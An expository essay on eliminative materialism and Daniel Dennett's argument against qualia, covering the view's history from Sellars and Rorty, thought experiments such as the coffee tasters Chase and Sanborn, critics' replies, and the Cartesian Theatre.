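# Dennett's eliminative materialism and how many philosophers accept it

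## What eliminative materialism says about the mind

Eliminative materialism is the view that some of the mental states ordinary people take for granted do not exist. Like other materialists, eliminative materialists hold that people are entirely physical. Most materialists think words such as "belief", "pain" and "sensation" refer to something real that goes on in the brain, even if people have made mistakes about it. Eliminative materialists think at least some of these words refer to nothing, like "witch" and "demon".

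The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) applied eliminative materialism to one part of mental life. He denied that there are qualia, the felt qualities that experiences seem to have, such as the particular way coffee tastes to the person drinking it. He did not deny that people have beliefs and desires. How he could reject one and keep the other depends on what the everyday picture of the mind contains and how a science can correct it.

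### The everyday picture

Folk psychology is philosophers' name for the everyday way of explaining behaviour by mental states. If Maria takes an umbrella to work, a colleague will say that she believes it is going to rain and wants to stay dry. Belief, desire, fear and hope are propositional attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a proposition, such as that it is going to rain. Folk psychology also explains behaviour by felt states. Maria snatches her hand from a hot pan because it hurts, and lingers over a meal because of how it tastes. These explanations depend on how the state feels, and hardly at all on what it is about. PhilPapers' *Eliminative materialism*, a short definition in the main online index of philosophical work, lists both kinds of state as targets of the view.

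Eliminativists have usually treated folk psychology as a theory. It has something like laws, such as that people tend to do what they believe is the best way to get what they want. It also posits beliefs and pains to explain behaviour, roughly as physicists posit electrons to explain instrument readings. On this view, folk psychology could turn out to be false, like any other theory, and the beliefs and pains it posits might not exist.

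Eliminative materialism does not require everyday talk about the mind to be a theory, as William Ramsey (2024) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Eliminative Materialism*. It needs only the claims that people's concepts of mental states set conditions anything must meet to count as a state of that sort, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Ramsey remarks that cherubs are presumably not part of any quasi-scientific theory, and that this is no reason to think there might be some. So a critic who shows that talk of beliefs is not really theorising has not yet refuted the eliminativist. They still disagree about what exactly the ordinary concepts require, and much of the dispute over Dennett is about that question.

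### Reducing and eliminating

When scientists explain something familiar in new terms, they sometimes keep it and sometimes conclude that it doesn't exist. Heat is the standard example of something they kept. Physicists found that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, and people still accepted that heat exists. Showing that a kind of thing exists and is really something more basic is called reduction.

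Chemists eliminated phlogiston rather than reducing it to something else. In the eighteenth century, they explained burning by supposing that burning materials gave off this substance. Lavoisier and his successors showed that burning materials take up oxygen instead, and nothing in the new chemistry was enough like phlogiston to keep the name. Scientists also eliminated the life force that some biologists had thought necessary to explain living things, once chemistry began to explain growth and reproduction without it. The same discovery can reduce one thing and eliminate another. The physics that reduced heat to molecular motion also eliminated caloric, the weightless fluid that earlier physicists had thought heat was.

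Whether an old concept is kept or eliminated depends on how far it lies from anything in the new account. Ramsey contrasts light, which physicists identified with electromagnetic radiation after giving up many older ideas about it, with the demons that people once blamed for bizarre behaviour. Modern theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit. Many cases between these two are unclear, and philosophers have no agreed measure of how much mismatch is too much. Stephen Stich, once a supporter of eliminativism, later used this gap to argue against it. The more a philosopher builds into the concept of pain or belief, the easier pain or belief becomes to eliminate. If pain is by definition something its owner can never be wrong about, a few cases of error would be enough to show that there is no pain, but they would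 not show this if pain is whatever state usually follows injury and makes people wince.

A related position is often also called eliminative materialism. Paul Griffiths has argued that psychologists should stop using the category of emotion because it groups automatic reactions such as fear with states such as jealousy or shame, which almost certainly depend on quite different mechanisms. He does not claim that nobody is ever afraid. Ramsey makes a comparison with weeds: botanists have no use for the category, though gardens are full of them. In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey insists on separating this sort of reclassification from eliminative materialism proper. The distinction seems worth keeping, because a philosopher can think "consciousness" is too loose a term for scientific use without taking a position on whether anyone is conscious.

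### The rival theories

Dualists hold that the mind, or at least conscious experience, is non-physical. Panpsychists hold that experience in some very simple form is a basic feature of all matter, and that human consciousness somehow arises from it. According to the identity theory, conscious states are brain states, so pain is a certain kind of activity in the nervous system. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes, its effects and its links to other states. On their view, a creature with a very different brain could be in pain, provided something in it played the same role.

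Eliminative materialists agree with dualists, and disagree with identity theorists, that mental states as common sense describes them do not reduce to brain states. Dualists think this is because mental states are non-physical, while eliminativists think it is because no such states exist. Eliminativists can also share a method with functionalists. In 1972, David Lewis proposed collecting common-sense platitudes about the mind and using them to define each mental state by its role. If something in the brain fills that role well enough, the state exists and is whatever fills the role. If nothing comes close, the term refers to nothing. Functionalists expect the roles to be filled, while eliminativists expect that some are not.

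Felt experience is a problem for every materialist on this list. In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem of consciousness" for the problem of explaining why physical processes are accompanied by experience at all. He argued that a neuroscientist might explain how the brain tells red from green and how it produces the word "red" without explaining why any of this feels like something. Dualists also appeal to zombies, imagined atom-for-atom duplicates of people that behave identically but have no experience. They argue that if such a duplicate is possible, the physical facts do not settle the facts about experience, and materialism is false.

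A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Eliminativists about phenomenal consciousness hold that there is no such further fact, so the hard problem has no subject matter and the zombie lacks nothing that people have. Nearly everyone is convinced that there is such a fact, however, and eliminativists must explain that conviction without appealing to experience.

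### How the idea arose

Hume was arguably an eliminativist about the persisting self, whose existence he denied in 1739. Ramsey traces the denial of mental states themselves to C. D. Broad's *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), which considers a "pure materialism" on which mental words describe nothing in the world. Broad quickly rejected this view as self-contradictory, because people who are mistaken in thinking they have minds are making a misjudgement, and a misjudgement is a mental state. Philosophers still press versions of this objection. Eliminativists reply that the objection assumes what they deny, namely that error and assertion require beliefs as folk psychology conceives them.

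Wilfrid Sellars made eliminative materialism a serious option, though he did not hold the view himself. His 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" ends with a story about a man called Jones. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* describes Jones's ancestors and neighbours as people who think, act and talk but have no concept of a thought as an inner episode. They acquire one by learning a theory and then training in its use. In Sellars's story, Jones invents the theory, modelling the inner episodes on speech, and his neighbours eventually learn to report their own thoughts without having to infer them. If this history is even possible, the ease with which people report their own minds does not prove that they observe them free of theory. The story made it possible to ask whether the theory might be wrong, although Sellars thought it correct. He held that thoughts and sensations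 are real and, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, "reconcilable with a broadly naturalistic metaphysics".

Quine, Dennett's teacher, questioned the need to posit mental states in a brief passage of *Word and Object* (1960). He argued that if scientists posit them to organise what they know about behaviour, the accompanying bodily states would organise it just as well: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" But he doubted that this was very radical, because he saw no real difference between repudiating pain in favour of a bodily state and identifying pain with that state. Paul Feyerabend, who thought there was a difference, published two papers in 1963 that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's chronology of his life, introduced the position now known as eliminative materialism. He argued that the common-sense notions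 of mental states are notions of something non-physical, and he accepted that any form of physicalism therefore implies that there are no mental states as common sense understands them.

Richard Rorty gave the fullest early statement of the view in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). He began from a difficulty for the identity theory, which is that if a sensation is strictly identical with a brain process, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. After-images can be dim or fading, and brain processes can be swift and have a location in the skull, but it sounds like nonsense to speak of a dim brain process or a swift after-image. J. J. C. Smart had tried to avoid this problem by translating reports of sensations into neutral language. On his account, someone who reports an orange after-image is saying that something is going on like what goes on when one really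 sees an orange. Rorty proposed what he called the "disappearance" form of the theory, in which brain processes are identical with what people now call "sensations" in the way that a form of psychosis is what people used to call demonic possession. Since we no longer think demonic possession exists, nobody need worry whether everything once said about it also applies to psychosis.

To support this, Rorty imagined a tribe whose members believe that a different demon causes each illness. After eating sacred mushrooms, their witch-doctors see a blue demon with a long nose beside a patient with epilepsy and a fat red one beside a patient with pneumonia. A visiting scientist would say that germs cause disease and that the witch-doctors are hallucinating. A clever witch-doctor could answer that the scientist has shown only that demons always appear along with germs. Rorty thought the scientist's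 one good reply would be that the account without demons is simpler. A future physiologist might say the same about sensations. Asked "What was I reporting when I said I felt a pain?", the physiologist would answer that it was a stimulation of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers of the period used as a stand-in for whatever goes on in a person in pain.

Rorty saw a weakness in comparing sensations to demons. People who stop believing in demons can still say that witch-doctors were having hallucinations or seeing mental images, but no similar explanation is left once we give up sensations, because they were already the mental items used to account for appearances. Rorty replied that people may have been reporting brain processes all their lives without knowing it, having learned as children to say "I'm in pain" when such a process occurred. His reply depends on the view that there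 is no awareness before language, which he thought Wittgenstein and his followers had established. Readers who think infants feel pain before they can talk will reject that view.

### One label for two claims

Rorty's wording left readers unsure what he was denying. Sometimes he wrote that there might turn out to be no sensations, which is elimination, and sometimes that sensations might turn out to be nothing but brain processes, which sounds like reduction. He treated these as two ways of saying that people could stop using the word "sensation" to refer to anything and still describe and predict the world as well as before. But given a good enough physics of molecules, the same is true of "table", and people do not say that there are no tables. Rorty answered that dropping "table" would be monstrously inconvenient, whereas dropping "demon" is easy. He conceded that "only a fanatical materialist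 would think it worth the trouble" to stop mentioning sensations. But if convenience is all that separates tables from demons, "there are no sensations" is a much milder claim than it sounds.

James Cornman introduced the name "eliminative materialism" in *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations* (1968). He used it for a materialism that tries to get rid of sensations, and contrasted it with the identity theory, which he called a reductive materialism because it admits sensations and identifies them with brain processes. He classed Rorty as an eliminative materialist who held that the word "sensation" picks out brain processes and that there are nonetheless no sensations. Cornman used the example of Zeus's thunderbolts to show that these two claims are consistent. The Greeks used that phrase to pick out electrical discharges, which exist even though Zeus never threw any thunderbolts.

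He then decided that sensations are not like that. Someone who calls a flash "Zeus's thunderbolt" is committed to believing in Zeus, and someone who calls a narwhal's tusk a "unicorn horn" is committed to believing in unicorns. Both beliefs can be shown to be false. But a person who says "I have a pain" need not be committed to anything beyond the pain. For the comparison to work, an eliminativist has to find a false belief hidden in the ordinary report, and Dennett's case against qualia is largely an attempt to do so.

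The confusion between reducing and eliminating the mental lasted into the 1970s. William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that either mental terms refer to nothing, or they refer to brain states and the view is ordinary reductionism. In 1974 Steven Savitt drew the now-standard distinction between theory changes that keep the old entities under a new description and those that drop them. By the time of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty had decided that the reductive and eliminative versions "should both be abandoned", a passage that *After Metaphysics* opens by quoting. *Method Before Ontology* reads the founders as offering a procedure for revising, replacing or eliminating psychological concepts under pressure from science, rather than mainly making claims about what exists, which would be settled afterwards. That reading fits Rorty and Quine fairly well, and Feyerabend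 less well.

### Eliminating some states and keeping others

Eliminative materialists need not apply the view to the whole mind. Rorty applied it only to sensations, because he held that thoughts raised many separate problems about meaning. From the 1980s, most of the discussion was about beliefs and other thoughts, after Paul and Patricia Churchland and, for a time, Stich argued that a mature science of the brain would have no place for beliefs. Dennett, like Rorty, focused on felt states. He argued in 1978 that the ordinary concept of pain is too confused to pick out anything real, and ten years later he argued the same about qualia in general, while defending talk of belief against the Churchlands.

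Denying that qualia exist and denying that beliefs exist are logically independent positions. If a quale must be private and infallibly known to its owner, while a belief need only be a pattern in behaviour that others can use to predict it, there may well be no qualia even if there are beliefs. A philosopher might also accept vivid felt experience but doubt that brains contain anything like beliefs. Any count of eliminative materialists must therefore specify which mental states they reject, and a survey about consciousness will not identify those who reject only beliefs.

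## Dennett's argument that there are no qualia

### The trouble with pain

Cornman had found no false belief implicit in ordinary reports of pain, but Dennett thought that people hold several beliefs about pain, some of which contradict one another. He argued this in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), which he also included in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981 edition).

Dennett began with a sceptic who is certain that no robot could feel pain, and asked what a theory of pain would have to cover before an engineer could build it into a robot. Much of his answer concerns drugs. According to the physiology he relied on, pain signals travel through the brain by two routes. The older route, through the limbic system, makes the animal want to escape the pain. The newer one, to the cortex, lets a person say where the pain is and whether it is sharp or dull. Morphine acts mainly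 on the older route. Patients who get it after a pain has begun commonly report that the pain is just as intense but that they no longer mind it, and lobotomised patients say much the same. Patients who get morphine beforehand say that they feel no pain at all.

In the 1940s some doctors used curare as a general anaesthetic, not realising that it paralyses the muscles but leaves sensation intact. Their patients lay still through major surgery and complained afterwards that they had felt every cut. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were small children, until one doctor took the drug himself and confirmed their account. Dennett imagined adding a second drug that wipes out all memory of the operation. Nobody would complain, yet few people would accept the mixture as a substitute for an anaesthetic. Patients' testimony could not show whether real anaesthetics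 also work this way, but Dennett thought physiologists could give a fairly good answer, because general anaesthetics suppress the part of the brainstem that arouses the cortex, and pain normally depends on that arousal.

The contradiction comes from two common convictions, that nobody can be wrong about being in pain and that pain is awful. Together they imply that anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. But the morphine patients apparently believe that they are in pain, and they are not undergoing anything awful. Dennett considered keeping both convictions by denying that these patients really believe what they report, on the grounds that nobody who understood the word "pain" could believe it of a state they did not mind. He rejected this because someone asked whether he was in pain would then have to answer that he was if he believed it, but that he couldn't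 be sure he believed it.

So at least one of the convictions has to be given up, and Dennett proposed giving up both. He recommended dropping every supposedly essential feature of pain and identifying pain with whatever state brain scientists find that normally produces the normal effects. If a theory had to fit all our ordinary intuitions, there could be no true theory of pain, and it would seem to follow that nobody ever feels any. Dennett called that conclusion outrageous and rejected it: "But of course we do." His proposal is closer to reduction than to elimination, since it keeps pain and drops only the common-sense definition of it. When he faced the same choice about qualia, he denied that they exist.

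### What Dennett denied

Dennett read the first version of his paper on qualia in London in November 1978 and revised it for years before publishing it as *Quining Qualia* (1988). The verb in the title is a joke about his teacher, W. V. Quine. In a satirical dictionary that Dennett edited, to quine is to "deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant".

Dennett granted that conscious experience is real and has properties. He said that when someone experiences a thing as being one way rather than another, this is because of some property of something happening in them at the time. But he denied that any of these properties is "special in any of the ways qualia have been supposed to be special".

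Dennett listed four properties that qualia are supposed to have. They are supposed to be ineffable, meaning that nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes or looks to them. They are intrinsic, so the quality belongs to the experience itself, whatever caused it and however the person reacts. (Being an uncle, by contrast, is relational, because it requires a niece or nephew.) They are private, so no test of behaviour or the brain could show whether two people's qualia are alike. And the person who has them apprehends them directly, without inferring them from evidence. These properties support one another. For example, if a quale is simple and intrinsic, it has no parts or connections to describe, which would explain why nobody can put it into words.

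Dennett illustrated the idea with an imagined machine that winemakers use in place of human tasters. Given a sample, it prints a chemical analysis and a verdict, such as that the wine is velvety but lacks stamina, and it is more accurate than human experts. Most people feel sure that the machine would still lack something they have when they taste wine. Anyone who feels this believes in qualia in the sense Dennett was attacking. He thought the mistake came earlier, at a step that seems harmless. He loathed cauliflower, and when he saw someone else enjoying it, he thought it must taste different to them. It is then easy to assume that the way it tastes is a separate item that would remain if one took away everything that causes the tasting and everything the taster does or believes as a result.

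Dennett thought the ordinary notion of qualia was too loose for formal proof, so he used fifteen "intuition pumps", short stories meant to draw out or weaken an intuition. He also wanted to shift the burden of proof. A biologist could call DNA *élan vital*, the old term for a supposed life force, but the term's bad history would make this foolish, and Dennett hoped to make people equally uneasy about "qualia". In a note, he called his position an instance of eliminative materialism and added that its difference from reductive materialism is often a tactical matter of how best to enlighten people who are confused. Materialists who accept qualia reply that his argument doesn't refute a more modest notion of them.

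### The neurosurgical prank

Dennett spent the longest on direct apprehension. In 1690 John Locke suggested that two people looking at the same object could see different colours and never find out, because both had learned their colour words from the same public objects. Dennett imagined a device that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. The receiver reports that the sky is yellow and the grass red, which seems to prove that the two see colours differently. Then a technician turns the plug round, and the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass. The only way to tell which way the plug should go is to rely on the two people's reports, which the device was supposed to check.

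In the 1960s and 1970s several philosophers tried to avoid the problem of comparing qualia between people by imagining a change within one person. In Dennett's version, the neurosurgical prank, a woman wakes to find that grass looks red to her and the sky looks yellow, though nobody else notices a change. It seems reasonable for her to conclude that somebody inverted her colour qualia in the night, and neurologists might discover how.

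Dennett answered with a story he called alternative neurosurgery. The surgeons could have crossed the wires early, perhaps in the optic nerve, so that everything further along receives the opposite of its normal signal. Or they could have altered only the links through which she compares today's colours with the ones she remembers. On the traditional picture, the first operation inverts her qualia, while the second changes only her reactions to them. She wakes with the same shock and tells the same story in both cases. She knows that something has changed, but she can't tell by introspection whether it was her qualia. She has to compare her past and present colours through memory, as two people would compare theirs through the cable, and she has no independent way to check her memory.

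### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett's most detailed case is about Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, two coffee tasters at Maxwell House whose job is to keep the flavour the same from year to year. After six years, Chase admits that he no longer enjoys the work. He says the coffee tastes just as it did when he arrived, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and doesn't like that taste any more. Sanborn has stopped liking the coffee too, but he gives a different reason. He says his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with some other part of his perceptual machinery, and the coffee no longer tastes that way to him. He accepts the other tasters' word that the coffee itself is the same.

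Chase may be right that only his standards changed. But the taste may have drifted too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same, in which case he is in the condition Sanborn describes without realizing it. Sanborn may also be right, or his standards may have risen while the taste stayed constant, so that he now misremembers how good the coffee used to be. Dennett compared this to returning to a childhood classroom and finding the desks smaller than one remembers, perhaps because memory stored their size relative to a body that has since grown. For either man, both the taste and the standards may also have changed a little.

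On his own, Chase can establish only that he now judges the coffee differently when he sips it, since he dislikes it and remembers liking it. Sanborn has exactly the same evidence. To learn whether his taste or his standards changed, Chase would have to compare the present taste with the taste of six years ago, but he has only a memory of that taste, and the memory may have shifted too. Checking from day to day doesn't help either. Sanborn does this and detects nothing, but he would also detect nothing if his taste or his standards were changing gradually.

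Outsiders can do somewhat better. They can give Chase blind tastings a few minutes apart. If he can't recognise a coffee he has just tasted, his claim to recognise a taste from six years ago looks weak. If he does very well and also knows a lot about styles of coffee, his story about growing sophistication gains support. Physiologists might find a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds, which would support his story. Dennett thought this sort of finding was realistic. Many psychologists had thought that the illusory edges people see in certain drawings came from high-level interpretation, until researchers found in 1984 that cells quite early in the visual pathway respond to them as they do to real edges.

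These tests work best at the extremes. When taste and standards have both changed a little, behaviour shows only their combined effect. If Chase now takes longer to give his verdict, he might be adjusting to an altered taste or thinking harder about quality. Physiological evidence can also fail to settle the question, as Dennett showed with another imagined operation. Surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and over time he adapts until he passes every test as he did before. Suppose physiologists trace the recovery to a change in the way his brain consults memory. His qualia may still be abnormal, with his memories altered to match, or the comparison with memory may happen before the qualia arise and restore them to what they were. Both explanations fit the physiological facts and everything Chase can notice.

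Dennett concludes from this that we do not apprehend qualia directly, since a person who must ask an expert about a property is not intimately acquainted with it. Chase's opinion that the taste has stayed constant is no better than his opinion that he has no fever, which is a hunch until he takes his temperature. If there are qualia, then either no one can know whether they have changed, or a person can at best infer it from the kind of evidence other people could collect.

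### Tastes and reactions to tastes

Perhaps the trouble came from separating the taste from the reaction to it. When Chase tells his wife his story, she says that adding the dislike changes the experience, and he comes to agree. On her account, he knows the taste has changed because he no longer likes it.

People call beer an acquired taste, but the experienced beer drinker in Dennett's next story insists that nobody could like the taste of a first sip. He would have given up beer if it had gone on tasting like that, so he concludes that the taste he enjoys now must be a different one. This view preserves his direct knowledge of the taste, but the taste is no longer intrinsic. If liking a taste is part of what makes it the taste it is, then the taste depends on its relations to other things in the drinker's mind. Chase, Dennett's coffee taster, has to choose whether the taste includes his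 reactions, and Dennett called this the heart of his case. If it does, the taste is relational, and if it doesn't, Chase can't tell whether it has changed. Most people find that they had never settled which of the two they meant, and Dennett took their hesitation as evidence that the everyday concept has no secure foundation.

He made the same point with the cauliflower cure, an imaginary pill that is supposed to make him like cauliflower without changing its taste. The pill works, and he says the taste is sort of the same, since cauliflower does not now taste like chocolate cake. But the experience is so different that he resists saying it tastes as it used to. The example is aimed at intrinsicality, the idea that a fixed taste lies behind all his reactions. It also counts against direct apprehension, because he cannot tell from his experience whether the taste has changed.

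Phenol-thio-urea, a chemical that tastes very bitter to about three quarters of people and is tasteless to the rest, also counts against intrinsicality. The difference is genetic, so, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett had pointed out, selective breeding of people could make the chemical bitter to everybody or tasteless to everybody without changing the chemical itself. Its bitterness is a relation between the chemical and its tasters. Many people accept this but say that the chemical is bitter because it produces an intrinsically bitter quale in the taster. Dennett asked why that effect shouldn't be relational as well. A banknote is worth something only because people will accept it, and we can explain its worth without assuming it has any intrinsic value.

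In *The Qualities of Qualia* (1997), David de Léon defended all four properties against these stories. He gave two replies to the beer drinker. The man may be wrong that the taste has changed, in which case people do come to like the taste of the first sip. Or he may be right, but his growing experience of beer may have caused the change without being part of the taste, a point de Léon took from the philosopher William Seager. The second reply seems sound insofar as a cause need not be part of its effect, just as a crack in a stone is not a relation to the frost that caused it. But it doesn't solve Chase's problem, because he can still be wrong about a taste that his reactions merely cause to change.

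Another way out is to reject the choice, as T. L. S. Sprigge did in an exchange that Dennett answered in *Living on the Edge* (1993). Sprigge proposed that a quality of experience might have an inherent nature and also be necessarily connected with certain behaviour. Dennett remarked that both sides had always assumed these to be incompatible, and that if his critics needed a revolution in metaphysics to answer him, he must have hit a nerve. He is right that the proposal would require a major change in metaphysics, but that does not show that Sprigge was wrong.

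Dennett also discussed real patients with damaged colour vision. Antonio Damasio and colleagues described a man who saw only greys in the left half of his visual field, and knew it. Another man, whom two neurologists had studied in the 1960s, could not name the colours he saw but sorted them without error, and was unaware of any problem. Dennett found that some philosophers had firm opinions about whether qualia are intact in such cases, and that their opinions conflicted. De Léon objected that people form their intuitions about experience from normal life, and that nobody expects the usual patterns of behaviour in a department store to hold when the store is on fire. De Léon seems right that a concept can be sound even if it doesn't settle strange cases. Dennett needs to show that the concept fails in ordinary cases too, and for that he has to rely on Chase.

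### Why experience seems indescribable

Dennett also had to explain why so many people think their experiences are ineffable or private if nothing is. He began with the cry of the osprey, which he knew only from a bird book's description of short, sharp, cheeping whistles. When he finally heard one, he learned something that the description had not given him. He proposed that he had discovered a detector in himself that responds to some complicated property of sounds, and that he could not yet specify the property except as whatever he had just detected. This could make it seem that he had met an indescribable quale.

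Dennett explains the ineffability of experience by comparing it to a trick that the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg used with a Jell-O box. Someone tears the box in two and gives one half to each of two people who will need to recognise each other. The torn edge is so irregular that nobody could describe it well enough for a forger to copy it, and the quickest way to specify its shape is to hold up the other half and say that it is the shape that fits this. The shape is still a public property of the cardboard. On this account, tastes and sounds are ineffable only in practice, because our detectors for them are so sensitive. They are private only in that one person's detectors may differ from another's, and ordinary tests could reveal how. Training also shifts the limit of what a person can describe. Someone who plucks the low string of a guitar, then sounds the overtone an octave up, and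 then plucks the open string again can hear the overtone inside a note that had seemed to have no parts.

Seager raised two difficulties, which de Léon reports with approval. Astronauts sometimes see brief flashes when a single particle strikes a few cells in the retina. Such an event carries very little information, yet what the flash is like is as hard to convey as the osprey's cry. Being slightly drunk also has a feel, but it doesn't seem to be the detection of anything. The flashes undermine the idea that experiences defy description because they are so rich in information. They don't undermine Dennett's second explanation, that people cannot look inside their own detectors, however simple, and mistake this for a special simplicity in what they detect. De Léon added that describing every relation among colours, for example that red is warm and seems to advance, still wouldn't tell a blind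 person what red looks like. Dennett would agree, but would deny that this leaves a further property to describe.

### Wrong about qualia, or without them?

Chase's case shows that people can be mistaken about whether a taste has changed. That is far from showing that tastes in the philosopher's sense don't exist, because people can be wrong about something that exists, as when someone with a normal temperature thinks they have a fever.

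De Léon's main objection is that Dennett attacked the wrong claim. In the cases of the prank, the coffee and the pill, someone compares a present experience with a past one, which depends on memory. Apprehending a quale directly only means being aware, without inference, of the one you have now. Dennett had met this reply before, usually in the form "I know how it is with me right now". He answered that if nothing follows from this knowledge, not even which of the stories about Chase is true, there is little point in claiming it. He quoted Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. The answer works against someone who claims only to know that the coffee tastes "like this". If Chase says more, for instance that it tastes bitter, he is classing it with other tastes, which again depends on memory. But a person looking at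 a red tile next to a green one can see that they look different without consulting memories of last week, and Dennett's main stories do not cover that kind of knowledge.

A second reply gives up certainty about qualia. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) defends a fallibilist theory, on which perception normally gives rise to particular, personal, subjective qualities that people can misjudge. On this theory, Chase's coffee has a definite taste for him, but he has misjudged its history. Dennett had already written in 1988 that he knew of nobody who would still say that Chase and Sanborn must both be right. He argued that his opponents had not noticed that if people can be wrong about their qualia in the way they can be wrong about room temperature, qualia lose the feature that set them apart from everything else.

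The disagreement is then about how much belongs to the concept of qualia, a question that Stich pointed out eliminativist arguments generally leave open. If "qualia" means, in part, something we know directly and securely, Dennett's cases come close to showing that qualia don't exist. But if philosophers merely used to believe that we know qualia this way, his cases show only that this belief was wrong, and qualia survive the argument just as heat survived the rejection of the caloric theory.

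The philosopher Don Ross took a third position in *Quining Qualia Quine's Way* (1993). He came to believe that there are no qualia largely because of Dennett, but Dennett's arguments didn't persuade him, and he worried that "Dennett has only wounded them". He was moved instead by Dennett's way of talking about experience without qualia, and he thought that qualia have no compelling evidence behind them, explain nothing reliably and create philosophical dilemmas that disappear when one drops them. This is an argument from economy, like Quine's question about why anyone should add mental states to bodily ones. It seems stronger than the argument from Chase's ignorance, though it can't persuade anyone who thinks that experience itself is the evidence for qualia.

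### The charge of verificationism

Dennett's critics think he relied on verificationism, the principle that there is no fact of the matter where nobody could check, to infer from our ignorance about qualia that they don't exist. The objection fits the case of Chase well. Dennett showed that neither Chase nor the physiologists could tell whether Chase's qualia had returned to normal after the surgery, and he treated this as a reason to drop the question. Someone who rejects the principle can say that one of the two stories is true even though nobody will ever know which, just as Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died.

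De Léon, following Seager, objected that verificationism is a rule about knowledge and unsuited to deciding what exists. He also doubted that the stories are beyond checking. He took the version in which qualia result from a comparison with memory, and imagined a juggler named Jonas whose memory links surgeons have altered. Jonas juggles 28 balls that differ only in colour. The colour he sees will depend on which remembered ball his brain uses for the comparison, so the balls should change colour as he juggles, and he will drop them. Someone whose wires had been crossed instead would not have this problem. The example depends on a crude picture of how the brain consults memory, and de Léon conceded that, without a worked-out model, Dennett might always adjust his story to avoid the objection.

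Seager argued that Dennett's verificationism is either so strong that it has absurd consequences for conscious experience or too weak to cast doubt on qualia. Dennett replied with a story about three horses that gallop round a track, each leading for a while, and then go back to the stable. A friend asks which horse won. There was no finish line, so there was no race to win, and one does not have to be a verificationist to say so. Dennett told the story about a different question, whether the brain revises an experience before or after it becomes conscious, but it also applies to Chase, who needs to know whether his brain made its adjustment before or after the point at which qualia appear. If there is no such point, neither answer is true.

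With this reply Dennett no longer relied on what people can find out. He claimed that no event in the brain marks the arrival of consciousness. Anyone who thinks there is such an event that nobody has located will say that the question still has a right answer. Dennett's grounds for the claim come from his own theory of consciousness, the multiple drafts model, and do not appear in "Quining Qualia".

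Dennett also defended a limited verificationism. In *The Message is* (1993), a reply to four other philosophers, he wrote that the principle makes sense precisely in the case of consciousness. Caesar's hairs were there whether or not anyone noticed them, but Dennett thought that how things seem to a person can only be understood through what the person judges or is disposed to do. He used "judge" loosely, to include fleeting states the person never endorses. To refute him, a critic has to find a case where something really seems a certain way to a person but the person's judgements leave undecided how it seems.

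Sydney Shoemaker, a functionalist who believes in qualia, used a thought experiment to argue that they could end up inverted in someone whose reactions are normal. Surgeons swap a few neighbouring shades of colour at a time, and the patient adapts after each operation, until her whole colour spectrum is inverted and all her reactions are back to normal. Dennett replied that Shoemaker would have to say that the colours stop seeming strange as she adapts but remain inverted. He saw no more reason to say this than to say that her qualia have returned to normal. He diagnosed an "illusion of subtraction", the conviction that the redness would remain if one took away every association, preference and response that goes with seeing red. His own example was the cuteness of babies. Short snouts and big eyes probably evolved to set off parental care, and he thought it implausible that a baby's face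 first produces a quality of cuteness in the mind, to which the adult then responds by cooing.

Dennett's opponents will answer that cuteness is a poor guide to redness or pain, and the example does not show that they are wrong. But it clarifies his objection to qualia, which is that nothing is left over for the unverifiable claims to be about. Seager pointed out that, on these principles, Dennett could not distinguish people who have conscious experience from people who have none but continually form false memories of it. Dennett agreed, and said that the apparent difference comes from bad concepts. Charles Siewert called the assumption behind this "third-person absolutism". Dennett disliked the label but accepted that it described his view. He replied that scientists take the same attitude to everything else they study and that Siewert had not yet worked out an alternative.

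## What Dennett puts in the place of qualia

Dennett's story about the three horses depends on the claim that the brain contains no finish line that things cross when they become conscious. He defended this claim in his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and in "Time and the Observer" (1992), a paper he wrote with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. Because he denied that experiences have qualia, he also had to explain what happens when someone tastes coffee or sees red, and why people are so sure that something more is going on.

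### The Cartesian Theatre

Descartes thought the brain had a centre, the pineal gland, which unlike other parts of the brain is not paired. He supposed that signals from the senses had to reach this gland, where they affected an immaterial mind, before a person could be conscious of anything. Most scientists have given up the immaterial mind, but Dennett and Kinsbourne thought many still pictured a place in the brain where the results of seeing, hearing and touching come together and the person becomes aware of them. They called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theatre, and belief in it Cartesian materialism.

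Nothing in the brain's anatomy looks like such a meeting place. The idea also has a philosophical problem, because a viewer inside the theatre would have to do everything Descartes assigned to the soul. If that work stays unexplained, the theory explains nothing, and if researchers divide it among smaller parts of the brain, those parts begin to repeat what the rest of the brain has already done.

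Dennett and Kinsbourne drew their main argument from timing. People see a distant firework before they hear it, because the light reaches them first. At that scale one can treat the observer as a point and infer the order of experience from the order of arrival. This doesn't work inside the head. The brain processes sounds 30 to 40 milliseconds faster than sights, and the psychologist Ernst Pöppel had calculated that this difference makes up for sound's slower travel when an event is about ten metres away. But Pöppel timed button presses. To time the experience itself, one must pick a spot in the brain, and the signal that reaches one spot first may reach another second. Dennett and Kinsbourne saw no reason why arrival at any particular spot should determine when the experience happens.

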